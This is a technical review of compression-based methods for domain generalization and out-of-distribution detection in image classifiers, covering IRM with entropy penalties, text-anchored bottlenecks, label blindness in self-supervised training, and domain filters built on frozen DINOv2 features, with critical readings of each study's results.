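A classifier can't be misled by a cue that its representation lacks. Achille and Soatto argued for compression on this basis, and several groups have since tried to use compression against domain shift. They penalize the information in Z during training, hoping to remove misleading cues and keep reliable ones. They accept some test error from information lost by the encoder in order to reduce the error added by the last layer.

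### Looking for a rule that holds everywhere

Most of these methods need training data from several *environments*, which are known domains such as different hospitals. Standard training, or *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), pools the data and minimizes the average loss. The *invariance principle* also requires that the same last layer be the best possible one in every environment. *Invariant risk minimization* (IRM), introduced in 2019, minimizes the average loss under this constraint.

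The usual test uses coloured handwritten digits. The label is whether the digit is 5 or higher, but a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a classifier that reads the digit is right 75% of the time. Colour matches the label on 90% of images in one training environment and 80% in the other, but on only 10% in the new domain. Standard training produces a classifier that relies on colour, because colour predicts the label better than the digit does in both training environments. IRM should reject colour, because the best probability to give a label based on colour differs between the two environments, while the best probability based on the digit is 75% in both.

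Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that, unusually, colour in this test gives information about the label even when the digit is known, because the colour follows the flipped label. The stable feature, the digit, is therefore only *partly informative*. It would be *fully informative* if colour added nothing once the digit was known. Ahuja and colleagues argue that the stable features are fully informative in most datasets labelled by people, since people label a cow by looking at the cow and not at the grass.

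With fully informative features, IRM may be unable to choose. Let shape be 1 for balls and 0 for boxes, and let stripes be 1 or 0. The label is always the shape, and stripes match it on most images. Consider a classifier that answers "ball" whenever

shape + ½·stripes − ¾ > 0.

The classifier is right on all four combinations, so it makes no errors in any environment, and IRM accepts it however many environments there are. But if stripes in the new domain are twice as bold, with a value of 2, a striped box scores 0 + 1 − ¾ = ¼, and the classifier labels it a ball.

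Ahuja and colleagues propose choosing, among the most accurate classifiers, the one whose score has the lowest entropy. If stripes match shape on 90% of images, the score above takes four values and has 1.47 bits of entropy. A score that uses only shape has 1 bit. A score that uses only stripes also has 1 bit, but it gives the wrong label on 10% of images. The lowest-entropy classifier without errors therefore uses only shape.

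The entropy penalty alone fails on the original coloured digits. Colour and digit group (low or high) each take 1 bit to represent, but across the two training environments colour carries 0.39 bits of information about the label and digit group only 0.19. The bottleneck objective, which is minimised, is 1 − 0.39β for colour and 1 − 0.19β for digit group, so colour, the misleading cue, scores better than digit group for every positive β. Ahuja and colleagues therefore combine the penalty with the invariance constraint.

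### What the method can guarantee

Their theorems for classification assume that the input is an invertible linear mixture of stable and spurious features. They also assume that a linear boundary in the stable features determines the label, apart from random label noise at a fixed rate.

The first result is that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible error in the new domain when two conditions hold. The stable features must be bounded and *strictly separable* in training, meaning that there is an empty gap between the classes, and they must be able to take any value in the new domain. Several boundaries fit in the gap, and the training data can't determine which one produced the labels. New inputs may fall where those boundaries assign different labels.

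To avoid this, Ahuja and colleagues assume *support overlap*, which means that the stable features take only values in the new domain that also occurred in training. What else is needed depends on the spurious features:

- If every combination of stable and spurious values also occurred in training, standard training and IRM both succeed, even when they use the spurious features.
- If the spurious features can take new values, both fail. Adding the entropy penalty to either one guarantees success, provided that the spurious features in training are a linear function of the stable ones plus noise.

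The penalty works because the spurious features are noisy. A score that uses them includes their noise, and removing that noise lowers the entropy.

For partly informative features, the main guarantee covers linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. In this setting, IRM succeeds with or without the information-bottleneck penalty, but the penalty alone fails. The guarantee doesn't require support overlap, but it does require more than twice as many environments as input dimensions. With 2,048 features and each hospital as an environment, that would mean over 4,096 hospitals.

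### How much it helped

Entropy is hard to calculate in a large network, so Ahuja and colleagues penalized the variance of the features instead. A network can reduce variance without losing information by shrinking all its features, so any benefit from this penalty doesn't have to come from compression. The table gives percent accuracy in the new domain.

| Test | Standard | Standard + penalty | IRM | IRM + penalty |
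|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, fully informative | 60.3 | 71.8 | 61.5 | 71.8 |
| Coloured digits, partly informative | 16.8 | 50.2 | 67.0 | 67.7 |
| Wild animals at a new camera location | 49.8 | 56.4 | 54.6 | 54.1 |
| Objects on coloured backgrounds | 22.7 | 31.7 | 18.5 | 25.1 |

The pattern mostly fits the theory. In the first row, a network trained on randomly coloured digits reached 99.0%, so the penalty closed about 30% of the gap. The task in the second row has only two classes, so 50.2% is no better than chance. The animal results come from three runs and vary by several points, so they are weak evidence.

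A more serious problem with the second row is that Ahuja and colleagues chose the strength of the penalties using images from the test domain, which nobody would have in practice. When they tuned using only images from the training environments, all four methods scored between 16% and 20%. On the fully informative digits, the results were similar with either way of tuning.

### When the spurious cue has less entropy

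Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, give an example where the penalty selects the wrong feature. The stable feature takes the values −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 and 4 equally often, and the label is its sign. The spurious feature is ±1 in one training environment and ±½ in the other, always with the same sign as the stable feature. In the new domain, the spurious feature has the opposite sign from the stable one.

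Each feature predicts the label perfectly in training, but the stable one has 2.6 bits of entropy and the spurious one has 1 bit. The penalty therefore selects the spurious feature, and the classifier is wrong on every input in the new domain. The invariance constraint doesn't help, because the sign of the spurious feature predicts the label equally well in both training environments. This failure is consistent with Ahuja and colleagues' guarantee, which requires the spurious feature to be the noisier one.

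The example depends on the encoder being linear. A nonlinear encoder could output just the sign of the stable feature, which also takes 1 bit. The two features would then tie, so the penalty still wouldn't favour the stable one.

Deng and Jia's repair uses extra labels:

1. Train a linear classifier with the entropy penalty.
2. Separate the part of the input that the classifier uses from the part that it ignores.
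3. Take a training example and make two altered copies, one with the used part set to a very large negative value and one with it set to a very large positive value. Ask a person to label both.
4. If the two labels are the same, the used part doesn't affect the label. Remove it from all the data and start again. If they differ, keep the classifier.

They prove that this method finds a classifier that works in the new domain for several kinds of spurious feature, even with a single training environment. Instead of support overlap, they assume the weaker condition that any linear rule on the stable features that is best in training is also best in the new domain.

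On coloured digits, their method was 60.0% accurate, compared with 43.8% for IRM with the penalty and 9.9% for standard training. It was not the best in every test on artificial data. In one test with a single environment, its average error was 21%, compared with 9% for IRM. The main practical difficulty is labelling, because pushing a photograph to an extreme along some direction may produce an image that no person can label. The method also uses labels for inputs outside the training distribution, so its success doesn't show that compression alone can find the stable cue.

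### Four criteria for what to discard

Federici and colleagues compared compression with three criteria that use the environment, E:

- **Bottleneck:** keep I(X;Z) low, without using E.
- **Independence:** I(E;Z) = 0, so Z doesn't reveal the environment.
- **Sufficiency:** I(Y;E|Z) = 0, so a given Z implies the same label probabilities in every environment. IRM approximates this.
- **Separation:** I(E;Z|Y) = 0, so images with the same label have the same distribution of Z in every environment.

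"Sufficiency" here means a *stable label rule*, which is different from a sufficient representation, where I(X;Y|Z) = 0. The raw coloured image is a sufficient representation but doesn't give a stable rule, because the relationship between colour and label changes between environments. A constant Z gives a stable rule if the label frequencies are the same in every environment, but it is useless for predicting labels.

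The chain rule connects the last three criteria:

I(E;Z|Y) + I(E;Y) = I(E;Y|Z) + I(E;Z).

If each label is equally common in every environment, I(E;Y) is zero, and separation is equivalent to having both independence and a stable label rule. If label frequencies differ between environments, independence and a stable label rule can't both hold.

Federici and colleagues tested the criteria on three versions of the coloured digits. In the original version, all digits are equally common in both training environments. In the second, the environment affects which digits are common, with low digits making up 60% of one environment and 20% of the other. In the third, it affects which labels are common, in the same proportions. Colour is misleading in all three. Based on their calculations, the table shows which cue satisfies each criterion by itself.

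| Criterion | Original | Digit frequencies differ | Label frequencies differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Digit and colour | Neither | Neither |
| Stable label rule | Digit | Digit | Neither |
| Separation | Digit | Neither | Digit |

A criterion is useful here when the digit satisfies it and colour doesn't. Federici and colleagues saw this pattern when they optimized the criteria directly. A stable label rule worked on the first two versions, separation worked on the first and third, and independence worked on none. Choosing a criterion therefore requires knowing how the environments differ.

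Neural networks did not always do as well as the criteria they were trained to meet. IRM stayed far from the best solution when digit frequencies differed, even though its goal of a stable label rule was the right one. Federici and colleagues suggest that IRM's constraint is too loose, and that the gradient of its penalty becomes too small to change the encoder. A network trained for separation did poorly when label frequencies differed because its training was unstable.

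The bottleneck can help or hurt, because its objective doesn't distinguish reliable cues from unreliable ones. In the original version, the full image has 0.32 bits of concept shift. Keeping only the digit reduces this to zero, while keeping only the colour raises it to 0.41 bits. Optimising the objective exactly would favour colour, but the networks did not follow it closely. Federici and colleagues say that whether a network drops colour, digit or handwriting style depends on its architecture. That is plausible, since some cues are easier for some layers to encode. But they got similar results when they replaced their fully connected encoder with a convolutional one, so their experiments don't demonstrate the effect.

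None of the four criteria can help if the training data contain no exceptions. If every environment shows cows only on grass and camels only on sand, the background looks like a perfectly stable cue.

### Do these methods beat standard training?

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, compared methods on five image collections from DomainBed, a benchmark suite in which researchers train on all but one domain and test on the one left out. Average accuracy was 63.3% for standard training, 61.6% for IRM and 62.6% for IRM with the entropy penalty. (The five figures for standard training average 62.5%, so one of them seems to be a misprint.) Averaging the network's weights over the course of training gave 66.9%, and adding IRM and the penalty to that reduced it to 65.1%. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026)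 also reports lower accuracy for IRM than for standard training, 81.1% against 83.8%, on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes.

Vuong and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty on PACS. Making it 100 times stronger reduced average accuracy from 88.1% to 75.8%. Almost all of the drop came from two of the four domains. Accuracy fell from 82.6% to 44.1% on sketches and from 82.4% to 75.9% on cartoons, but barely changed on photographs (97.7% to 97.5%).

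Their explanation is that a heavily compressed network can discard shape and still label photographs and paintings, because these also have colour and texture, but a sketch has little except shape. They prove that a minimal representation loses some information about the stable features unless certain conditions hold, such as training domains that cover all combinations of stable and spurious features. When those conditions don't hold, they expect a minimal representation to favour simple cues such as textures and backgrounds.

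A newer method has had much better results. In *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck*, Lyou, Choi and colleagues (2026) give each class a fixed target, or *anchor*, which is a language model's representation of a phrase such as "a photo of a dog". They train an image network to place each image near its class's anchor. Two penalties pull images of the same class together and move their average towards the anchor. This approximately reduces the superfluous information, I(X;Z|Y).

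With a ResNet-50, average accuracy on the same five collections was 75.4%, compared with 68.3% for the best competing methods and 64.0% for a new last layer on frozen ImageNet features. The main comparison has no row for tuned standard training. The closest control is their own method without the two penalties:

| Collection | Anchors only | Anchors and penalties |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 92.6% | 96.9% |
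| OfficeHome (household and office objects) | 73.4% | 79.0% |
| DomainNet (345 classes) | 35.5% | 58.3% |

So compression improved labelling in all three. The meaning of the words mattered less on OfficeHome, where random anchors reached 76.6%, than on DomainNet, where they reached 36.4%.

Lyou and colleagues attribute the improvement to removing domain information. In a two-dimensional plot of the features, cartoon and sketched houses formed one cluster with their method but stayed apart with a competing method. That fits their explanation, but a plot of one class can't show that no domain information remains.

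The penalty also can't remove every misleading cue. If texture always matches the label in training, it provides no information beyond the label, so I(X;Z|Y) is zero for a Z that contains only texture. If texture matches the label on only 90% of images, the same Z has 0.47 bits of superfluous information, which the penalty discourages. Mismatches are more likely when the training data covers several varied domains, which may be why this kind of compression can work on these benchmarks.

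### Better labelling, worse detection

Lyou and colleagues train networks to remove domain information, while Yang, Kar and colleagues conclude that detectors need representations that preserve it. Both can be right because the two groups are solving different problems.

Suppose that crowded glands always mean a tumour and that half of all slides show a tumour. Stain colour (dark or light purple) matches the label on 90% of training slides but on only 10% of slides at a new hospital. The detector must also reject green images from another domain, in which crowded and sparse patterns are equally common.

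| What Z keeps | What the last layer uses | Accuracy at the new hospital | Lowest possible detection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glands and colour | Colour | 10% | 0% |
| Glands | Glands | 100% | 50% |
| Glands and colour | Glands | 100% | 0% |

Unlike the first classifier, the second removes colour from Z, which corrects every label at the new hospital but makes the green images impossible to detect. The third classifier labels the images correctly and can also detect the green ones, because it keeps colour in Z and ignores it only when choosing a label. Stable labelling requires that the *prediction* not depend on colour, which is a weaker requirement than removing colour from the representation.

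The damage to detection isn't certain either, since an encoder that ignores the shade of purple may still respond to green.

One way to get the third classifier's behaviour would be to compress only the last features and let the detector use earlier layers. In the medical tests of *OpenMIBOOD*, earlier layers were much better at revealing foreign images. But the gradient of a penalty on the last features also reaches the earlier layers, so they could lose colour too. Lyou and colleagues report labelling accuracy and Yang, Kar and colleagues report detection, so their results don't show how much of one a real network has to give up for the other.

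## Do unlabelled training and pretrained features avoid the failure?

According to the collapse theorem, a classifier loses domain features because predicting the labels doesn't require them. Two obvious remedies are to train without labels or to use features from a network already trained on a much wider range of images. In experiments, both have worked very well on foreign domains but poorly on new classes within the training domain.

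### Blind to the label instead

Earlier in 2025, Yang, Yu and Desell proved a counterpart to the collapse theorem for training without labels. Such training still needs a task, called a *surrogate task*, which researchers usually create from the images. For example, they may rotate each photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees at random and train the network to predict the rotation. Suppose the input has two independent parts, one that determines the answer to the surrogate task and one that determines the label. A minimal sufficient representation for the surrogate task then contains no information about the label. Yang, Yu and Desell call this *label blindness*.

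If the photographs show faces and the label is the expression, an angry face is as likely to be upside down as a happy one. A minimal representation Z therefore contains the 2 bits that identify the rotation and nothing about the expression. Every upright face gets the same Z, so a detector that uses Z can't flag an unfamiliar expression.

The proof is almost the same as the one for domain feature collapse. It includes the same false step about representations that depend on both parts of the input, and the same repair works.

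The same gap between training and use also exists here. The proof doesn't rule out that a network trained only on happy and sad faces could respond to an angry face in a new way. The gap is probably less important here, because an angry face has much in common with the training faces, whereas a handwritten digit looks nothing like a colon slide. The gap disappears if the unlabelled training set includes every expression. Whether a face is unfamiliar then depends only on its expression, about which Z has no information.

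### Some possible label always goes missing

Federici, Dutta and colleagues had already proved a broader result, the *no free generalization* theorem. If a representation Z has more information about the input than another representation Z′, there is always some label about which Z has information and Z′ has none. In the simplest case, Z is the entire image X, and Z′ is a compressed version with less entropy.

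To construct the missing label, line up the images as in Achille and Soatto's proof about nuisances, but with one line for each value of Z′ instead of each class. If Y is an image's relative position in its line, Z′ has no information about Y. But Z′ and Y together identify the image, so someone who knows Y needs at most H(Z′) more bits to work out X. Therefore

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) ≥ H(X) − H(Z′).

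The image has at least as much information about Y as the compression removed.

Yang, Yu and Desell correctly conclude that no unlabelled method can detect new classes under every possible labelling, but their theorem applies equally to representations from supervised training. The missing label may also be one that nobody wants, such as a position in an arbitrary line. Whether unlabelled training loses a *useful* label depends on the surrogate task.

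Some surrogate tasks preserve it. SimCLR, a popular method, makes two randomly altered copies of each image and trains the network to match them. Suppose that either copy, V₁ or V₂, is enough to determine the label, and that Z, which the network computes from V₁, keeps everything V₁ reveals about V₂. The label is part of what the copies share, so

H(Y|Z) ≤ I(V₁;V₂|Z) = 0,

and Z determines the label. Federici, Dutta and colleagues use this condition to justify training without labels.

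Strict label blindness therefore doesn't apply to SimCLR under these ideal conditions, but real training may not meet them. A random crop can remove the mouth and much of the expression with it. The network may also match the copies without keeping everything they share. Picking the right match out of 256 photographs takes only 8 bits, which hairstyle and pose might provide.

### Testing on withheld classes

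To test for label blindness, Yang, Yu and Desell withheld a random quarter of the classes in a dataset and measured how well detectors flagged images from those classes. They call this the *adjacent* OOD benchmark. The withheld images come from the same source as the normal ones, so differences in camera or style don't help the detectors. Domain Bench later used the same method for its in-domain tests.

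Yang, Yu and Desell also prove that a random training sample always has some chance of missing a class, but that chance can be tiny. With 100 images from two equally common classes, it is 2⁻⁹⁹. Their better argument is that a dataset of today's diseases can't include a disease that first appears next year.

The benchmark used seven facial expressions, 196 car models and 101 kinds of food. The table gives the AUROC for five of the detectors, averaged over three random splits, where random guessing would score 50%.

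| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised classifier, softmax confidence | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| SimCLR, nearest neighbours | 52.0% | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Rotation prediction, nearest neighbours | 46.1% | 51.1% | 49.7% |
| Diffusion inpainting | 54.7% | 53.8% | 52.9% |
| CLIPN | 44.2% | 81.1% | 84.9% |

Diffusion inpainting covers parts of an image, fills them in with a generative model, and measures how much the result differs from the original. Like the SimCLR and rotation detectors, it trains without labels, and all three were close to chance on faces and cars. The supervised classifier did better but still accepted most of the withheld images, with an FPR@95 between 81% and 89%.

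The failure was milder on CIFAR-10, where SimCLR with nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 77.6%, compared with 85.3% for the supervised classifier. Yang, Yu and Desell suggest this is because the classes look less alike. Features that help a network match two copies of an airplane photo are also likely to separate airplanes from dogs, but features that match two copies of a face photo may describe the person rather than the expression.

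SimCLR's features were excellent for detecting foreign domains, even though they were nearly useless for detecting a new expression. With CIFAR-10 as the foreign dataset, the nearest-neighbour detector's AUROC was 99.7% for the network trained on faces, 98.1% for cars and 99.8% for food. The test may have been rather easy, since enlarging CIFAR's tiny pictures to the network's input size makes them blurry.

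### Why captions helped with cars but not faces

CLIPN builds on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, and adds training to recognise when a class name doesn't fit an image. It needs only the names of the normal classes, with no further training on their images. For cars and food, the table shows the best of its three scoring rules. On faces, another rule reached 58.7%, which is still poor.

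Yang, Yu and Desell looked at the captioned images used to train CLIPN. Many car captions gave the make and model, and the food captions used words in much the same way as the dataset's labels. But captions containing "angry" often accompanied pictures without a human face, such as an angry fist. The training therefore linked "BMW 3 Series" to the right kind of image, but did much less to connect "angry" with a particular facial expression.

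This explanation is plausible, but it is based on sample images rather than a controlled experiment. One could test it by retraining the model with more captions about facial expressions. Differences between expressions may also be harder to see than differences between cars.

The captions used to train CLIPN serve much the same purpose as labels, so CLIPN isn't evidence that labels are unnecessary. The withheld classes may also have appeared in its training data. If the captions included the withheld car models, CLIPN only had to recognise a familiar car and check that its name wasn't on the list of normal classes. That would be useful in practice, but a new disease wouldn't appear in the captions.

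### Freezing or fine-tuning

Yang, Kar and colleagues tried the second remedy with the pretrained network DINOv2. They left its weights unchanged, or *frozen*, and measured how far each input's features were from those of nearby training images. Averaged over ten single-domain datasets, this detector accepted only 0.9% of images from new domains, but 79.7% of images from withheld classes. Fine-tuning the same network on the labels made the detector much worse with new domains, where it accepted 25.4% of images, but better with withheld classes, where it accepted 61.9%.

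This is some of the best evidence that supervised training can damage the detection of foreign domains, because the starting network and the detector are the same. But the damage varied a lot between datasets. The table gives FPR@95 for the nearest-neighbour detector.

| Dataset | New domains, frozen | New domains, fine-tuned | New classes, frozen | New classes, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
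| Colon tissue | 0.0% | 1.6% | 67.4% | 31.2% |
| Clothing | 1.8% | 8.4% | 65.6% | 68.5% |
| Satellite | 0.3% | 23.4% | 69.1% | 29.8% |
| Food | 0.6% | 48.4% | 80.0% | 70.8% |
| Yoga | 1.7% | 51.2% | 83.7% | 79.2% |

On colon slides, fine-tuning more than halved the error on new classes but hardly affected detection of new domains. This fits poorly with the theory, which treats such uniform images as ideal conditions for collapse. The colon network also had far more updates in which to discard domain features than the yoga network, because its dataset has about twenty times as many training images and both networks trained for the same number of passes.

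The colon result also counts against a claim by Yang, Kar and colleagues that a single representation learned from one domain can't be optimal for both kinds of detection. They offer no proof, and the information-theoretic argument doesn't imply the claim, because an exact copy of the image keeps all its information about both class and domain. The difficulty is finding a compact representation that lets simple detectors use both kinds of information.

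For the same reason, poor detection of new classes doesn't show that the frozen features lack class information. *Beyond the Class Subspace* says these features have "no class-discriminative structure", and reports that a Mahalanobis detector using them accepted 100% of the withheld colon classes. But a nearest-neighbour detector using the same features accepted only 67.4%, with an AUROC of 73.0%, so the features must contain some information about tissue type.

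A compromise is to freeze the pretrained network and train only a new last layer on the labels. The features don't change, so a detector that uses them works as well as before. *Beyond the Class Subspace* cites a finding by Kumar and colleagues that full fine-tuning can be up to 7% less accurate than this approach on shifted data, even when it is more accurate on familiar data. But the frozen features may not describe the details that matter for a specialised task, such as grading tumours.

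### A filter in front of the classifier

Yang, Kar and colleagues instead keep both networks, the frozen one for detecting new domains and the supervised one for detecting new classes. They call the first stage a *domain filter*. The full procedure is:

1. Compute the frozen DINOv2 features of every training image.
2. For each training image, measure the distance to its 50th nearest neighbour in the training set.
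3. Set a threshold at the 99th percentile of these distances.
4. Reject a new input if its own distance to the 50th nearest training image is above the threshold.
5. Pass the remaining inputs to an ordinary detector that uses the supervised network.

They prefer this to averaging the two detectors' scores because the frozen network's poor scores on new classes would weaken the supervised detector, and the supervised network's poor scores on new domains would weaken the filter.

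The table shows the average FPR@95 for the ResNet-50.

| Second-stage detector | New domains, no filter | New domains, with filter | New classes, no filter | New classes, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 25.8% | 2.5% | 64.4% | 64.3% |
| ReAct | 47.7% | 4.1% | 71.9% | 72.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 16.2% | 11.8% | 59.9% | 60.0% |

With nearest neighbours as the detector, the filter reduced the error on new domains in all five random splits of every dataset, for all three kinds of supervised network. The improvement was smaller with Mahalanobis, which is strange because the filter should reject much the same foreign images whichever detector follows it. The software may have combined the scores differently for Mahalanobis.

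The filter also has drawbacks. Every input must pass through a second network, and the first stage rejects about 1% of normal inputs. For the whole system to accept 95% of normal inputs, the second detector must accept about 96% of those it receives, which makes it slightly more lenient with new classes. The average effect was small for the ResNet-50 but larger for the fine-tuned DINOv2, whose nearest-neighbour error on new classes rose from 61.9% to 65.2%. On butterflies, DINOv2's error rose from 77.6% to 87.5%. There are few training images of each kind of butterfly, so new pictures of familiar species may often fall beyond the threshold.

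Moving the threshold to the 99.9th percentile reduces the share of normal inputs wrongly rejected to about 0.1%, but raises the average error on new domains from 2.5% to 7.7%.

A detector that used only the frozen features accepted just 6.6% of foreign images, so those features weren't the main reason for the filter's 52.5% error on the rock photographs. But that detector was allowed to reject 5% of normal images, whereas the filter's threshold was set to reject only 1%. Only about a dozen training images lie beyond that threshold, so a few odd photographs can raise it a lot. The threshold was about 1.78 for rocks, compared with 0.47 for colon slides.

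DINOv2 might have trained on images similar to the foreign ones, which would make the test too easy. Yang, Kar and colleagues address this with chest X-rays, which they consider new to DINOv2. Its frozen features separated X-rays from colon slides with an error of 0.1%. But X-rays are grey and the slides are mostly pink and purple, so a simple colour check might separate them equally well.

A harder test would use slides from another hospital, which the classifier might still label correctly. The filter only measures how unusual an image is, so it can't distinguish a harmless change of stain from a change that makes the labels unreliable.

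### Training with a teacher

Running two networks takes a lot of compute, so *Beyond the Class Subspace* proposes *teacher-guided training*, which uses frozen DINOv2 as a teacher only during training. For each training image, the method takes the teacher's features, subtracts their overall average, and removes the directions that separate the class averages. The remainder describes how images of the same class differ, for example in lighting or texture.

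The classifier, or student, has an extra output that predicts this remainder from its own features. Its loss is

cross-entropy + λ(1 − cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the predicted remainder and the teacher's, and λ sets the weight of the second term. In the main experiments, λ was 1. After training, engineers discard the teacher and the extra output, so the classifier costs no more to run than before.

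With this method, a Z that holds only the label is no longer enough, because the student also has to predict differences between images with the same label. The method doesn't require foreign images, but the teacher's features reflect its training on many domains.

The table gives the ResNet-50's average FPR@95 over eight datasets, before and after adding the teacher.

| Detector | New domains, before | New domains, after | New classes, before | New classes, after |
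|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 25.6% | 13.9% | 70.1% | 59.1% |
| ViM | 26.4% | 15.7% | 70.1% | 60.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 35.0% | 22.7% | 70.3% | 68.4% |
| Softmax confidence | 51.3% | 42.2% | 73.0% | 66.7% |

For the first three detectors, the error on new domains fell by 10.8 to 12.3 percentage points. (The abstract gives 12.9 for nearest neighbours, which doesn't match the results table.) The drop with Mahalanobis closed nearly half the gap to the frozen teacher, whose error was 1.1%. Accuracy on familiar classes also improved on five of the eight datasets, by up to 7.7 points for rocks, but fell by 4.1 points for yoga.

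With Mahalanobis, the improvement was almost as large for new classes as for new domains, 11.1 points compared with 11.6. Restoring domain features can't easily explain this, because the withheld classes have the same domain as the normal ones. The teacher may have helped the student learn better features in general. The nearest-neighbour results fit the theory better, with a gain of 12.3 points on new domains but only 1.9 on new classes.

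The method helped much less when the student was also a DINOv2 network, reducing its Mahalanobis error on new domains only from 22.3% to 21.5%. *Beyond the Class Subspace* suggests that the teacher had little to add because the student started with the same features. But that explanation fits poorly with the claim that fine-tuning removes domain features. A student that loses those features should benefit greatly from a teacher that still has them, and if the student keeps them, the poor detection must have another cause.

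The value of λ is also hard to choose. On satellite images, the error with softmax confidence was 20.7% at λ = 0.5, 11.4% at 1, 23.8% at 1.5 and 14.5% at 2. This irregular pattern suggests that much of the variation is noise. A designer with only normal images also couldn't tell which setting worked best on foreign ones.

### What the repairs prove

The domain filter's success fits Yang, Kar and colleagues' theory but doesn't confirm it, though they describe it as "strong empirical evidence". The filter never uses the supervised network's features, so it would reject a handwritten digit whether that network had lost all its domain information or kept it in a form the detector couldn't use. Similarly, rejecting every image without pink or purple would improve a colon classifier's results, but it wouldn't show what the classifier's features contain.

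Teacher-guided training is more informative because it changes the classifier's own features. But it also adds a second training signal from a network that has learned from many more images, which could help even a classifier that had lost no domain information. Useful controls would be to use a teacher trained only on the same single domain, or to apply the same method to classifiers trained on many domains. If the multi-domain classifiers improved just as much, domain feature collapse would be a poor explanation for the improvement.

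The repairs don't refute the theorem either, because they don't meet its assumptions. The theorem applies to a network trained on a single domain to predict only the labels. CLIPN adds captioned images from elsewhere, and the filter and the teacher add what DINOv2 learned from a wide range of photographs.

Mondal, Jiang and Sundaramoorthi (2025), in *A Variational Information Theoretic Approach to Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add assumptions about the distribution of foreign inputs instead. Their objective rewards features that have different distributions for normal and foreign inputs, and uses an information bottleneck to remove information that doesn't help distinguish the two. Compression is compatible with detection here because the bottleneck preserves information about whether an input is foreign, not about its label. But someone must first specify what foreign inputs are like,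 and the features depend on that choice.

SimCLR may provide a better test of the theory, because it changes the training task without necessarily adding outside data. Yang, Yu and Desell mention no pretraining for their SimCLR networks. Their SimCLR network trained on food accepted 0.0% of CIFAR-10 images and 1.4% of CIFAR-100 images. In Domain Bench, a network trained on food with a similar contrastive loss that also used labels accepted 44.0% of foreign images. This suggests that labels, rather than single-domain data alone, cause much of the damage, as the theory predicts. But the Domain Bench figure is an average over eight foreign datasets, so a fair comparison would require testing both networks on the same images.
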